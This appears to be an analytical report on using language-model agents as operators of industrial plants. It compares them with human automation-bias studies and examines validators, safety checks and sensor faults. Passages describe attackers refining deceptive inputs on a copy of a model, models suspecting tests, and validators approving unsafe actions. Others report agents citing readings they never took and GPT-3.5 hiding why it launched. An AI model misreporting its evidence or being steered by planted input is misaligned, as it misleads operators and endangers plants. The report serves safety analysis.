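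Fixed rules and a language model together classified each fault, and human operators received the diagnosis through a dashboard and a chat program. The system had no authority to change the network. Vieyra doesn't name the model or say how many diagnoses came from it rather than the rules, so the large number of faults is weak evidence of how much the model was tested.

Vieyra's main finding is that the system gave confidence scores of 0.80 or more to faults that, under its own rules, were too unclear to settle without a person. If true, this is a serious problem, because operators have less reason to check a diagnosis with a high score. But Vieyra doesn't report how many of these diagnoses were wrong, and a score of 0.80 would be fair if about 80 percent were right.

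Vieyra also argues that operators trusted the system too much, because only 65 of 4,485 feedback records, or 1.4 percent, were real corrections by a person. But the software had closed the rest automatically, so the 1.4 percent doesn't measure trust or the error rate. Operators may have agreed with the diagnosis, never looked at it, or fixed the fault without recording a correction.

The report proposes three measures for such systems, and two of them are flawed. One correlates the model's confidence with the share of its diagnoses that people did not correct. These should rise together in a good system, but Vieyra treats a positive correlation as a warning sign. The other flawed measure compares how often repairs are quick with how often diagnoses go uncorrected. If half the repairs were quick and only the other half had uncorrected diagnoses, the system would get a perfect score even though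 the two signals never agreed on any fault. The threshold for a quick repair is also generous, at anything under 150 hours.

Vieyra published the report on the forum LessWrong, which marked it as automatically rejected under a rule against work that a language model wrote or edited. The data come from one site, and no outside reviewer has checked them. The rejection itself doesn't make the data false, and an automatic filter can be mistaken.

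One finding is plausible even without much statistical support. The system looked up written instructions for each type of fault, and 89 percent of the additions to them covered the two most common types. Rarer types had only generic instructions for weeks, and nothing alerted the staff to this. A system like this could look accurate on average and still do badly in a rare incident, which is when operators most need help.

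### False actions, time pressure and human operators

A useful test of an AI operator has to include many runs in which nothing is wrong. An agent that stopped the kiln every day would have saved the timber from the drifting sensor, but it would also have ruined the sawmill's production. According to Elektroniktidningen, slowing or stopping one machine can affect the rest of the process. In the control-room simulation, a team that shut the reactor down at the first strange message might rarely lose a safety function, so it would look excellent if lost functions were the only measure.

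False actions are also harder to define than missed faults. The safety layer in Daejeon blocked commands that exceeded its limits, but a command can stay within every limit and still be a mistake. *OperAItor* (2026) makes this point about agents that run chemical processes. To count false actions, researchers have to decide in advance which actions would be reasonable given the readings the agent had.

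A small number of runs also leaves the rate of false actions uncertain. If an agent took no false action in 14 fault-free runs, its true rate could still be as high as 19 percent at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, researchers would need about 300 runs with no false actions. On a real plant with three-hour runs, that would take more than a month of continuous operation. A simulated kiln could do it much faster, so it makes sense to measure false actions in simulators and use a smaller number of live runs to check that the simulator is realistic.

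The agents faced little time pressure in the live runs. The test program prompted them to continue every ten minutes, and the plant took from 15 minutes to more than an hour to respond. At Three Mile Island, an operator made the decisive mistake of cutting the emergency water less than five minutes into the accident, before an agent on a ten-minute cycle would have checked the plant a second time.

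Some designs deal with this by giving the agent a deadline. In the system described in *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents first try out their recovery plans in a simulation, and the plant's safety system takes over if they find no safe plan in time. How well this works depends on how often the agents miss the deadline, so a test should count missed deadlines separately from wrong decisions. For the fastest processes, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises against language-model agents because a model takes too long to write its answer when a plant needs a reaction within milliseconds.

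Human operators would also have to face the same scenarios with the same instruments. In the kiln case, if experienced sawmill workers watching the agents' screen had also missed the drifting sensor, the remedy would be more or better instruments. If they had noticed it, the fault would lie in how the agents used the readings they had.

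## People and AI systems compared as operators

Psychologists tested how people respond to wrong automated readings decades before anyone ran such tests on language models. Many people, including professional pilots, did badly. A fair comparison therefore measures an AI operator against real crews rather than an imaginary crew that checks everything.

### Students with an unreliable monitoring aid

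*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a computerized aid in a flight simulator with students who had only their instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and the numbers.

The 80 students each spent a little over an hour at the simulator. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, pressed a button when their plane passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that displayed a message when something needed a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a false instruction in another 6.

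An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
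| False instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed about two thirds of its false instructions, although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six. Students with the aid also missed 41 percent of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Skitka counted any response to these events, right or wrong, as noticing them. This partly explains why the unaided students missed so few of them but got only 82 percent of the ordinary events right.

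Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that students without the automated aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the 12 events where the aid failed, but not of the whole session. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would be worth having until it failed on about a fifth of events. Even at the rate tested, it would not be worth having if mistakes on the 12 failures did nearly twice as much harm as other mistakes. The difference in harm could easily be that large in an incident, because aids tend to fail on unusual events.

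The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over the job tended to follow its false instructions more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

Skitka also writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the findings contradictory. But the table behind this remark shows negative correlations between errors and the share of failures that students estimated. On this reading, students who thought the aid failed more often followed it less, as one would expect.

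A further experiment tested whether adding a second person reduces missed events. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, in which one student served as a co-pilot who did multiplication problems and also watched the instruments. On average, participants missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events, or 31 percent, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people had watched independently and each missed 31 percent of events, both would have missed the same event only about 10 percent of the time.

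Ordering students to check every instruction didn't reduce the number of events they missed, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Training them about the two kinds of error did reduce the number of false instructions they followed.

### Professional pilots and a false fire alert

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had about two dozen of them fly a simulator with modern automated displays. During the simulation, an automated message indicated an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. In interviews, the pilots had insisted that they would only reduce the power to idle after such an alert.

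The five missing signs should have been treated as strong evidence against a fire. If each sign appeared in 70 percent of real engine fires, independently of the others, all five would be absent in only 0.3⁵ of fires, or about 1 in 400. The signs may not be independent, since a small fire could leave every instrument unaffected, but their absence would still be a good reason to prefer idle power, which a pilot can reverse at once.

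Pilots also tended to "remember" signs of fire that had never appeared, and the agent in Daejeon reported readings it had never taken. An operator's own account of an incident is therefore a poor record of what it observed, whether the operator is a person or an AI agent.

### Experts, training and workload

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. In one experiment they cover, pilots with around 440 hours of experience caught more of an aid's failures than non-pilots did, but both groups became complacent. In another, experienced air traffic controllers were much less likely to notice a developing conflict when their prediction device failed than when they worked without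 one.

People became complacent about automated aids mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. They were less complacent when an aid's reliability varied over time, which suggests that people stop checking a machine because it has been consistently right.

The conclusion about training seems a little too strong, because Skitka's trained students followed fewer false instructions. Alberdi (2009) raises a different objection, that words like "over-reliance" can misdescribe what people are doing, in which case training treats the wrong cause.

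A busy person may have good reason not to look at a gauge. If an aid announces 94 percent of events and rarely raises a false alarm, the absence of a message cuts the odds of an event to about a seventeenth of what they were, so the person's attention is better used on other tasks. The students in Skitka's study don't seem to have used it that way, though. Their joystick tracking was no better with the aid, and they found the task just as difficult.

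### Distrust after false alarms

People can also learn to ignore an alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots did a task similar to flying while a display warned them about other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and their flying improved. Ignoring alerts freed their attention for flying, but it could also lead them to ignore a real one.

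Human operators sometimes discount real warnings. The crew at Three Mile Island had become used to a hot drain pipe, and the captain near Mount Salak went further and switched off the terrain warning. In laboratory tests, many people respond to alarms at about the rate the alarms are correct, which ignores the harm a missed alarm can do. At the invented gas plant, only 9 percent of alarms are real, but every alarm is worth at least a look at the gauge. An operator who responded to a random 9 percent of them would ignore about 91 percent of the real leaks.

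An AI operator won't tire of repeated alarms, but a language model's input may include a log of fifty dismissed ones. Engineers should test whether such a log makes the model dismiss the next alarm.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's undergraduate thesis, reports one of the few experiments that have given people and language models the same decision, in this case a problem much like Petrov's. Each of 113 people read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 105 seconds to study 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first.

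Some participants saw only the indicators. Others also saw risk assessments that Tao had written but that were presented as coming from an AI system trained on military data and using the same 25 indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the assessments were sensible in all four crises. For another, one of the four was a clearly unreasonable warning. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

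The share of people who launched was 8.8 percent without the AI, 31.4 percent with an AI that had been right so far, and 9.1 percent with one that had failed once. Given the total of 113 people, these percentages correspond to 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 31.4 percent figure is about 18 to 48 percent.

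Four correct assessments were also a weak reason for trust, because a system that is right less than half the time would get four in a row right about once in 20 tries.

Tao then ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the same crises ten times in each condition. Neither model ever launched in the fifth crisis when it had no AI assessment. With the assessment from an AI that had been right so far, GPT-3.5 launched 9 times out of 10 and GPT-4 launched 4 times. The result is clear for GPT-3.5 but only suggestive for GPT-4, because a gap at least as large as GPT-4's would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time if the assessment had no effect. In 5 of its 9 launches, GPT-3.5 didn't mention the AI and justified the strike by calling the indicators themselves high-risk.

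In the launch decisions, people and GPT-4 began to favor a strike when they put the chance of an enemy launch at roughly 61 percent. If that was their threshold for acting, they treated a needless nuclear strike as only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike before a real attack. For GPT-3.5, whose threshold was about 54 percent, the ratio is 1.2. A real president would presumably see a much larger difference, so many participants may have treated the exercise as a game.

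Tao lists other limits. About 68 percent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the study used only one crisis. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the effect might be deference to any confident adviser. Both models are also several generations old.

Tao takes the low launch rate after an earlier AI failure as evidence that showing people such failures protects them against automation bias. That may be true, but the only warning in the test crisis was false, so people who had learned to ignore the AI would do just as well as people who had learned to check it. Distinguishing the two would require a crisis in which the AI correctly warns of something the indicators barely show.

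### What an AI operator can observe

An AI operator usually has no senses apart from its data feed. This is a handicap near noisy, hot or leaking equipment, but human senses did not always help in the accidents described so far. The Three Mile Island crew knew that their pumps were shaking and misread the cause. The Tupolev's crew could see the other plane and still descended into its path. In cloud, a pilot's inner ear can signal level flight during a turn, so instructors teach pilots to trust their instruments. The handicap is small in a remote control room, where people also have only screens.

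An AI operator also can't go and look at the valve. A crew can send someone, whose observations don't depend on the instruments' power supply or database. In the gas plant, suppose a worker with a handheld detector finds 95 percent of real leaks and wrongly reports a leak after 2 percent of false alarms. If a missed leak is as bad as 50 needless shutdowns, the average loss per alarm is 0.24 of a needless shutdown when the crew follows the worker's report, 0.50 when it checks the gauge, and 0.91 when it shuts down at once. Sending the worker takes longer than checking the gauge, but it is still better as long as fewer than about 6 percent of leaks would ignite during the walk.

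That calculation leaves out the danger to the worker, who may be walking into gas. At a staffed plant, the AI can ask for the same inspection, so its main disadvantage is the time it takes to reach someone. Its disadvantage is much greater at an unstaffed site, unless the owners install cameras or a robot.

An AI operator doesn't get tired and can read every channel at once, since software can compare thousands of values every second. But an ordinary program that calculates residuals has the same advantages, and the record of language-model agents is less impressive. In Daejeon, agents had tools for searching the plant's history but seldom used them, and one model often described the plant without reading its instruments.

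Tao's experiment supports the same conclusion. The two language models were given all 25 indicators and didn't have a person's limits of attention or memory, yet both launched more often with the AI assessment. If the GPT-4 result is real, lack of attention can't fully explain automation bias in either people or models. An AI's tirelessness helps engineers only if a program puts the relevant readings into every prompt, and even then the model may follow the wrong reading.

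### How errors spread and how fast they take effect

Copies of one model share the same trained weights, so they may make the same mistake in the same situation, as GPT-3.5 did when it launched in nine of ten runs. Suppose 100 plants face the same rare fault, and each operator has a 1 percent chance of mishandling it. If the operators err independently, an average of one plant fails, and the chance that ten or more fail is below one in a million. If all 100 plants use copies of one model that always err together, the average is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that every plant fails. This may not matter much for unconnected sawmills, but a hundred power stations failing at once on one grid could be far worse than a hundred failures spread over years.

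People's errors aren't independent either. The pairs in Skitka's study missed as much as people working alone, nearly all of the pilots shut down the same healthy engine, and the crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island interfered with the emergency water in the same way. One advantage of using copies of one AI system is that a developer can correct a known fault in all of them within days, whereas nobody passed the lessons of Davis-Besse on to other operators.

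Tao recommends running several AI aids separately, without letting them read one another's outputs, and training them on different data.

An AI operator may also act before a person can object. Although the Lion Air captain was already at the controls, he countered the automatic nose-down movements much later than Boeing had assumed. Someone supervising several machines from an office would be slower. Speed helps when the right action is well established, as with a collision command or a reactor trip, and delay would do great harm, but it is dangerous when the AI proposes something unusual that nobody can reverse. Designers can impose a waiting period on such commands without slowing the rest. Language-model agents aren't always fast, as the ten-minute cycle in Daejeon showed.

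### Deliberately false data and suspected tests

Attackers can feed false data to an AI operator, as the tests with falsified search results and hostile messages showed, and they can do the same to people. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while it replayed recordings of normal readings to the control room. Because their screens looked normal, the staff had no better defense than a language model would have had.

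The AI is more exposed than a human crew in one respect, because an attacker can practice on a copy of the model. If each draft of a deceptive message has a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who tries 300 drafts has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. A message that works on the copy will probably also work on the model at the plant. An attacker who tried 300 drafts on a particular night crew would be noticed.

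An AI operator might also mistake a real incident for a test. Developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like an evaluation, and a plant incident resembles one because it involves an unlikely chain of failures. There is little direct evidence about how this mistake would affect an operator's actions.

Human operators, like AI systems, can doubt whether an incident is real or a test. On September 11, 2001, when a controller called the military for help with a hijacked plane, the person who answered asked whether it was "real-world or exercise". The controller knew it was real and said so immediately.

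Suspecting a test shouldn't change the AI's decision. Let t be the probability that the incident is a test, in which nothing real is at stake, and let p be the probability of a leak if the incident is real. Then

average cost of shutting down = (1 − t) × (1 − p) × C

average cost of carrying on = (1 − t) × p × M

The factor (1 − t) appears in both lines and cancels, so the action threshold is still C / (C + M). Unless the AI is certain that it is in a test, it should act as if the incident were real. Engineers can check whether it does by running the same scenario with and without hints that it is an exercise.

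### Responsibility

An AI operator can't be punished by a court or lose a license. Whether this makes it a worse operator depends on how much accountability improves people's decisions, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of their pilots feel accountable and found no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In a separate experiment, students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer automation errors.

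The bigger risk may be the AI's effect on the people around it. Students in Skitka's study followed more false instructions when they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility. A supervisor who thinks the AI is in charge could stop checking it for the same reason, even though the company and its staff are still accountable for the result.

### What developers tell their models about limited information

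Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Neither document was written for industrial plants, but both cover acting on limited or false information.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules for its Claude models, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It thinks clear rules make most sense when errors would be so serious that people need to predict and evaluate the model's behavior, or when the model's judgment may not be robust enough. An incident at a hazardous plant meets both conditions, so this reasoning supports fixed rules for the most dangerous decisions there.

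Anthropic also says people must be able to stop a model because it may have mistaken beliefs or a "limited understanding of context". It wants Claude not to undermine this oversight even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. An AI operator that followed this principle would stop closing a valve when an authorized person told it to, though it could still object. The principle is much less helpful when nobody is there to give the order.

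The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company notes that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. A plant's owner would have to find out which guidance the plant's model was trained to follow.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the risk that a third party misleads a model, for example with instructions hidden in a website. OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also wants the model to limit the harm from factual and other mistakes by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

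Much of this concerns what the user wants, which is rarely the difficulty in an incident. Everyone at Three Mile Island wanted the core to stay covered with water, but the crew were wrong about whether it was. A revision from August 2026 is more relevant to that problem. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A gauge reading is a premise here if the AI bases its plan on it.

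AI systems may not follow written guidance. Anthropic admits that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. In the experiments with falsified tools, telling agents to report conflicts reduced their use of false outputs by at most 3 percentage points.

### Caution and the danger of waiting

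Many people conclude from these weaknesses that an AI operator should be more cautious than a human one, taking small, reversible steps where possible and calling a person when the readings conflict. They have good reasons. Nobody has measured the error rates of AI operators over long service, their mistakes may repeat across many plants, and an attacker can prepare for them. Reversible steps limit the damage from errors and attacks, including errors that nobody has anticipated. The person called may also have evidence that never reached the AI.

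The reply is that waiting is also a decision, and during an incident it can be the worst one. Calling for help takes time, and the person who answers may know less than the AI does. They may also see the plant only through the AI's summary, which would put them in the same position as the student with the monitoring aid.

Suppose the AI's proposed action is wrong in 10 of every 100 incidents. A person who rejects wrong instructions about a third of the time, as Skitka's students did, would prevent only three or four of those mistakes. If an accident caused by delay does as much harm as one caused by a wrong action, asking this person is worthwhile only if the delay causes accidents in fewer than three or four of the 100 incidents. Students in a simulator are a poor stand-in for a plant's engineers, who could catch far more mistakes, but an owner should measure how many they catch before relying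 on their check.

The cautious action also varies with the situation. A model told only to be careful could cut the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, or pull over, as the Cruise car did. The instruction has to specify the step that is safe for the equipment in its current state.

An AI operator can often act and still ask a person what to do. At the gas plant, closing the valves briefly gives it time to call someone. At a reactor that has already shut down, it can keep the emergency water running while it asks, because too much water is usually easier to correct than too little.

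## Checks between the AI operator's decision and the plant

Even a careful AI operator will sometimes propose the wrong action, so engineers put other programs and equipment between its decision and the plant. The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* can illustrate these checks. Its reactor turns isopropyl alcohol into acetone and hydrogen at 3.0 bar. In one simulated fault, the pressure sensor starts to read 1.2 bar too low, so the display shows 1.8 bar.

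The ordinary controller closes the hydrogen vent until the display shows 3.0 bar again, when the real pressure would be 4.2 bar. Suppose an AI operator also relies on the low reading and proposes raising the target pressure to 3.3 bar. The real pressure would then rise toward 4.5 bar. The plant's protective system cuts the heating and opens the vents at 4.0 bar, and stops the plant at 4.35 bar.

### Evidence and permission

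In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent submit each action as a structured record. The record names the action, the suspected fault, the evidence, the checks already made and a way to recover if the action goes wrong. A program then applies a series of checks called ADMIT and rejects the action if it fails any one of them.

*OperAItor* tests a version in which a program keeps its own log of measurements, alarms and pump states, and the agent has to cite entries from it as evidence. The agent's diagnosis doesn't count. This check would catch an agent that cites a reading it never took, as one did in Daejeon, but it would miss the wrong pressure, because 1.8 bar is in the log.

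The checks also require the agent to verify a measurement before it changes a target. If the program only confirms that the record lists this step, an agent can pass by claiming to have done it. A stronger check would look for the tool call in which the agent compared the pressure with independent evidence.

The plant did have such evidence from a monitoring program that compared 42 measurements and controller outputs with their usual pattern. In a separate trial, the program detected the biased pressure sensor within a minute. It couldn't always identify the cause, since a blocked vent and a biased pressure sensor look similar at first. A simple diagnosis program ranked a real fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios and among its top three candidates in all 20. An AI operator should therefore have to address any such warning about a reading it relies on, even before anyone knows which instrument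 is wrong.

Permission to act is a separate question from evidence. Misra and colleagues distinguish agents that may only advise, agents that may propose actions for a person to approve, and agents that may act alone within fixed limits. An agent can lose authority during an incident if the evidence gets worse, but it can't gain authority by arguing that it needs more. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions, so an agent that hasn't found the fault can still pass by holding the plant steady. An agent with the right diagnosis can fail if it proposes something it has no authority to do.

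The proposal to raise the pressure to 3.3 bar would probably pass here too, because the agent may choose any target from 2.5 to 3.4 bar. Reducing the agent's authority would help only if something had already detected that the reading was bad.

### Three kinds of validator

A validator is a program or model that accepts or rejects a proposed action before the equipment receives it. A rule-based validator checks whether the named pump exists, whether a target is in range and whether the agent followed the procedure. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a digital twin, applies the action there and calculates the result. A language-model judge evaluates the proposal using a description of the plant.

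Rule-based checks are fast but can't predict the effect of an action. A temperature target can be within its limits and still be out of reach because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation can reveal this, but it takes longer. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* therefore recommends allowing many attempts with a rule-based validator and only a few with a simulation. It also recommends telling the agent which limit its plan would break and by how much, so it can find a better one sooner.

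Extra attempts give a bad action more chances to get through. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate how fast this risk grows. If a validator wrongly approves an unsafe action with probability α, and an agent makes k unsafe proposals, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^k

If the validator wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe proposals (α = 0.05), the chance that it approves at least one is 19 percent after four unsafe proposals and 40 percent after ten. These figures assume that the validator's errors are independent. If one faulty sensor causes all of them, retrying adds no risk, but the validator may already have approved the first unsafe proposal.

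As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the validator work out the whole set of permitted actions from its own evidence, without looking at the agent's proposal. If the chance that this set contains any unsafe action is below 5 percent, the chance of executing an unsafe action at that step is also below 5 percent, no matter how often the agent tries or how it chooses.

### Results from the simulated chemical plant

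*OperAItor* compares these validators in 20 scenarios, half with one fault and half with two or three. The agent could change targets and the production rate, start spare pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment. It had up to four attempts to get a plan approved. In scenarios where the plant would have stopped without help, the faults cleared at least 10 minutes after the time it would have stopped. The agent had to keep the plant running until the faults cleared and through the recovery.

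Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows how often it stopped with each model and validator. "Fixed checks" are the ADMIT checks on the record, the evidence, the hazard and permission.

| Model | No validation | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed checks | Fixed checks plus simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
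| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For the first three models, agents cut the stops from 18 to 7 without validation and to between 5 and 8 with it, so nearly all of the improvement came from having an agent. Most agents also failed the same seven scenarios whichever validator was used, which left the validators little room to improve the result. Four of these scenarios involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapor from the distillation column back into liquid, and three involved a leak in the drum that collects the liquid.

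The fixed checks made a large difference only for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, and probably not by blocking bad actions. In four scenarios, a single pump failed and the agent could recover by starting the spare. Llama did nothing in all four without validation, but started the spare within two and a half minutes with the fixed checks. Rejecting actions can't by itself make an inactive agent act, so the improvement must have come from something else in the set-up, such as the form the agent had to fill in, the feedback on rejected plans or a different planning step.

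Vyas and Mercangöz, who wrote *OperAItor*, also helped develop ADMIT. They ran each combination only once. If the checks prevented six of Llama's stops and caused none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The difference between 13 stops with no validation and 15 with the judge could easily be due to chance.

The judge was a second call to the same model that had made the proposal, so it may have shared that model's mistakes. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, warns of this problem in agents built on one base model.

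Validation seemed to matter more in another set-up, where GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. The plant stopped 9 times with no validation, 11 with the judge, 5 with the simulation, 5 with the fixed checks and 6 with both. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and the unvalidated agent lowered its target level, so the controller drained it faster. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. The simulation-based validator chose a plan that cut production and saved liquid, and the plant kept running.

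After four failed attempts, the judge and the fixed checks sent no new command, but the simulation could still send the best plan it had seen if the predicted result was better than doing nothing. This fallback mattered because the simulation approved the first proposal in only 3 percent of GPT-5 nano's decisions in the five-minute set-up.

The fixed checks also had gaps. In a separate test, a program submitted an improper proposal in each of the 20 scenarios, and the checks blocked 12. Of those, four tried to bypass a protective function, six lacked evidence for an emergency measure, and two skipped steps in a procedure. *OperAItor* does not explain the other eight.

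These results all come from a simulation whose clock stopped while the agent and validator worked. Mistral with the simulation averaged 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) per decision, while GPT-5 nano with the fixed checks took 28 seconds. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later unless someone intervened. In real time, one decision by Mistral with the simulation would have taken almost all of those 6.9 minutes.

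The stop counts also measure lost production much better than danger. A plant stop means that the protective system worked or, in a few cases, that the simulation failed to find a solution, not that an accident happened. *OperAItor* puts the loss without an agent at $399,000, but about 90 percent of that comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

### The sensor-bias scenarios

Five of the 20 scenarios included the pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar low. When this was the only fault and no agent intervened, the plant stopped after about three hours. In another scenario, the vent also lost capacity, and the plant again stopped after nearly three hours. A third combined the biased sensor with a failed pump that the agent could replace with a spare.

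The remaining two were among the seven scenarios that most agents failed. One added a leaking drum, and the other added a loss of condenser cooling and a failed pump. Agents mostly failed with those leaks and cooling losses even when the sensor worked, so the stops don't show that the wrong reading misled them.

These scenarios also didn't test whether a simulation-based validator can cope with a wrong reading, because the validator never depended on the displayed value. Its simulation was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including every fault already present, and it started from the real pressure. If the agent proposed a target of 3.3 bar, the validator would start at the real 3.0 bar, account for the sensor's error, and predict that the pressure would pass the 4.0 bar limit.

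In a real plant, the simulation would have to start from the instrument readings. From a reading of 1.8 bar, it would predict a rise to 3.3 bar, a comfortable 0.7 bar below the limit. It would therefore approve the action, even if its equations described the reactor perfectly.

### Validators and agents that share a sensor

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this problem in general terms as a common-cause failure. A safety filter can repeat the planner's mistake if both use the same corrupted camera data, map or internal state.

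*GUARDIAN* (2026) tests safety filters in a simulation of a system that had to stay inside a circle. An attacker altered the measurements so that the estimated position shifted toward the center while the real one drifted outward. A standard safety filter that relied on the estimate failed to keep the system inside the circle, but a filter that allowed for the estimate's possible error kept it inside.

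Such an allowance works only if it is large enough. If the reactor's validator allowed for a pressure error of 0.3 bar, it would still approve the target of 3.3 bar, because 3.6 is below the limit. With an allowance of 1.2 bar, it would reject that target, but the highest permitted target would then be 2.8 bar, too low for the plant to run at its normal pressure. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that filters which learn their own uncertainty have the same weakness, because the margin is too small if they underestimate it. A second pressure sensor of a different kind would let the validator detect the error without restricting the plant all the time.

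Wan and colleagues prove that no validator can make up for information it doesn't have. Suppose the plant could be in either of two states that call for different safe actions. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of permitting an unsafe action, β is the chance of failing to permit a useful one, and δ measures how well the available readings separate the two states. δ ranges from 0, when every reading is equally likely in both states, to 1, when no reading can occur in both.

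δ is 0 for the water tank with the motionless level gauge, because a stuck gauge and a leak gave the same readings. If a validator wrongly lets the operator stop the inflow in only 1 percent of leaks, it will also wrongly refuse in at least 99 percent of the cases where the gauge is stuck and the operator should stop the inflow. A second gauge that raised δ to 0.95 would lower the minimum sum of the two error rates from 100 to 5 percent.

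Only new information about the tank changes δ, so asking the agent to reason harder or a second model to review its plan doesn't change it.

### Execution and confirmation

An approved action can be out of date by the time the equipment receives it. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, explains that a language-model agent works from a snapshot of the situation and doesn't see what changes while it writes. A plan that was well reasoned for that snapshot can be unsafe a few minutes later. A program should therefore reread the relevant instruments just before it sends the command, and cancel the approval if the readings have changed. This check would not catch a stuck sensor, because its reading never changes.

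After execution, the operator needs to know whether the equipment responded. For a spare pump, it could look for several signs.

| Sign | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control system accepts the start command | The command arrived | The pump may not have started |
| The motor draws its normal current | The motor is running under load | The liquid may be going to the wrong place |
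| A flow meter downstream shows flow | Liquid is moving through that pipe | The meter may be stuck at an old value |
| The level in the next vessel recovers | The plant is responding | The level may be recovering for another reason |

Each sign is stronger if the operator recorded in advance what it expected to see and by when. The *Tutorial* suggests keeping the simulation's prediction after approval and comparing it with the plant's actual response. If a pump should restore the flow in 30 seconds and hasn't after two minutes, it needs attention, even if no alarm has sounded.

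In the pressure example, this comparison would make things worse. The agent predicts that the pressure will rise to 3.3 bar, the faulty sensor reads 3.3 bar, and the plan appears to have worked. Gas flows out of the vent faster at a higher pressure, so the controller needs a smaller valve opening for the same flow. An operator that checked the vent position and gas flow would see that they didn't fit a pressure of 3.3 bar.

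Confirming that an action worked also takes time. The reactor's pressure loop needed about 33 minutes to settle after a change. An agent that checks after five minutes may conclude that its action failed and repeat it. In one scenario with a failing vent, the GPT-5 nano agent that could intervene every five minutes kept cutting production and changing the pressure target until the rest of the plant became unstable. The plant stopped about four hours into the run, after the original fault had cleared. *OperAItor* doesn't show whether longer pauses would have prevented this, but before acting again, the operator should know how long the plant takes to respond to each action.

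### The independent protective system

If every earlier check approves the higher target, the last defense is the protective system. In *OperAItor*, the agent can't change this system's limits or override its commands. The system also uses the actual pressure rather than a sensor reading, so it would cut the heating and open the vents at 4.0 bar. A real protective system has to rely on sensors. If it used the reactor's faulty pressure sensor, it wouldn't act until the actual pressure reached 5.2 bar.

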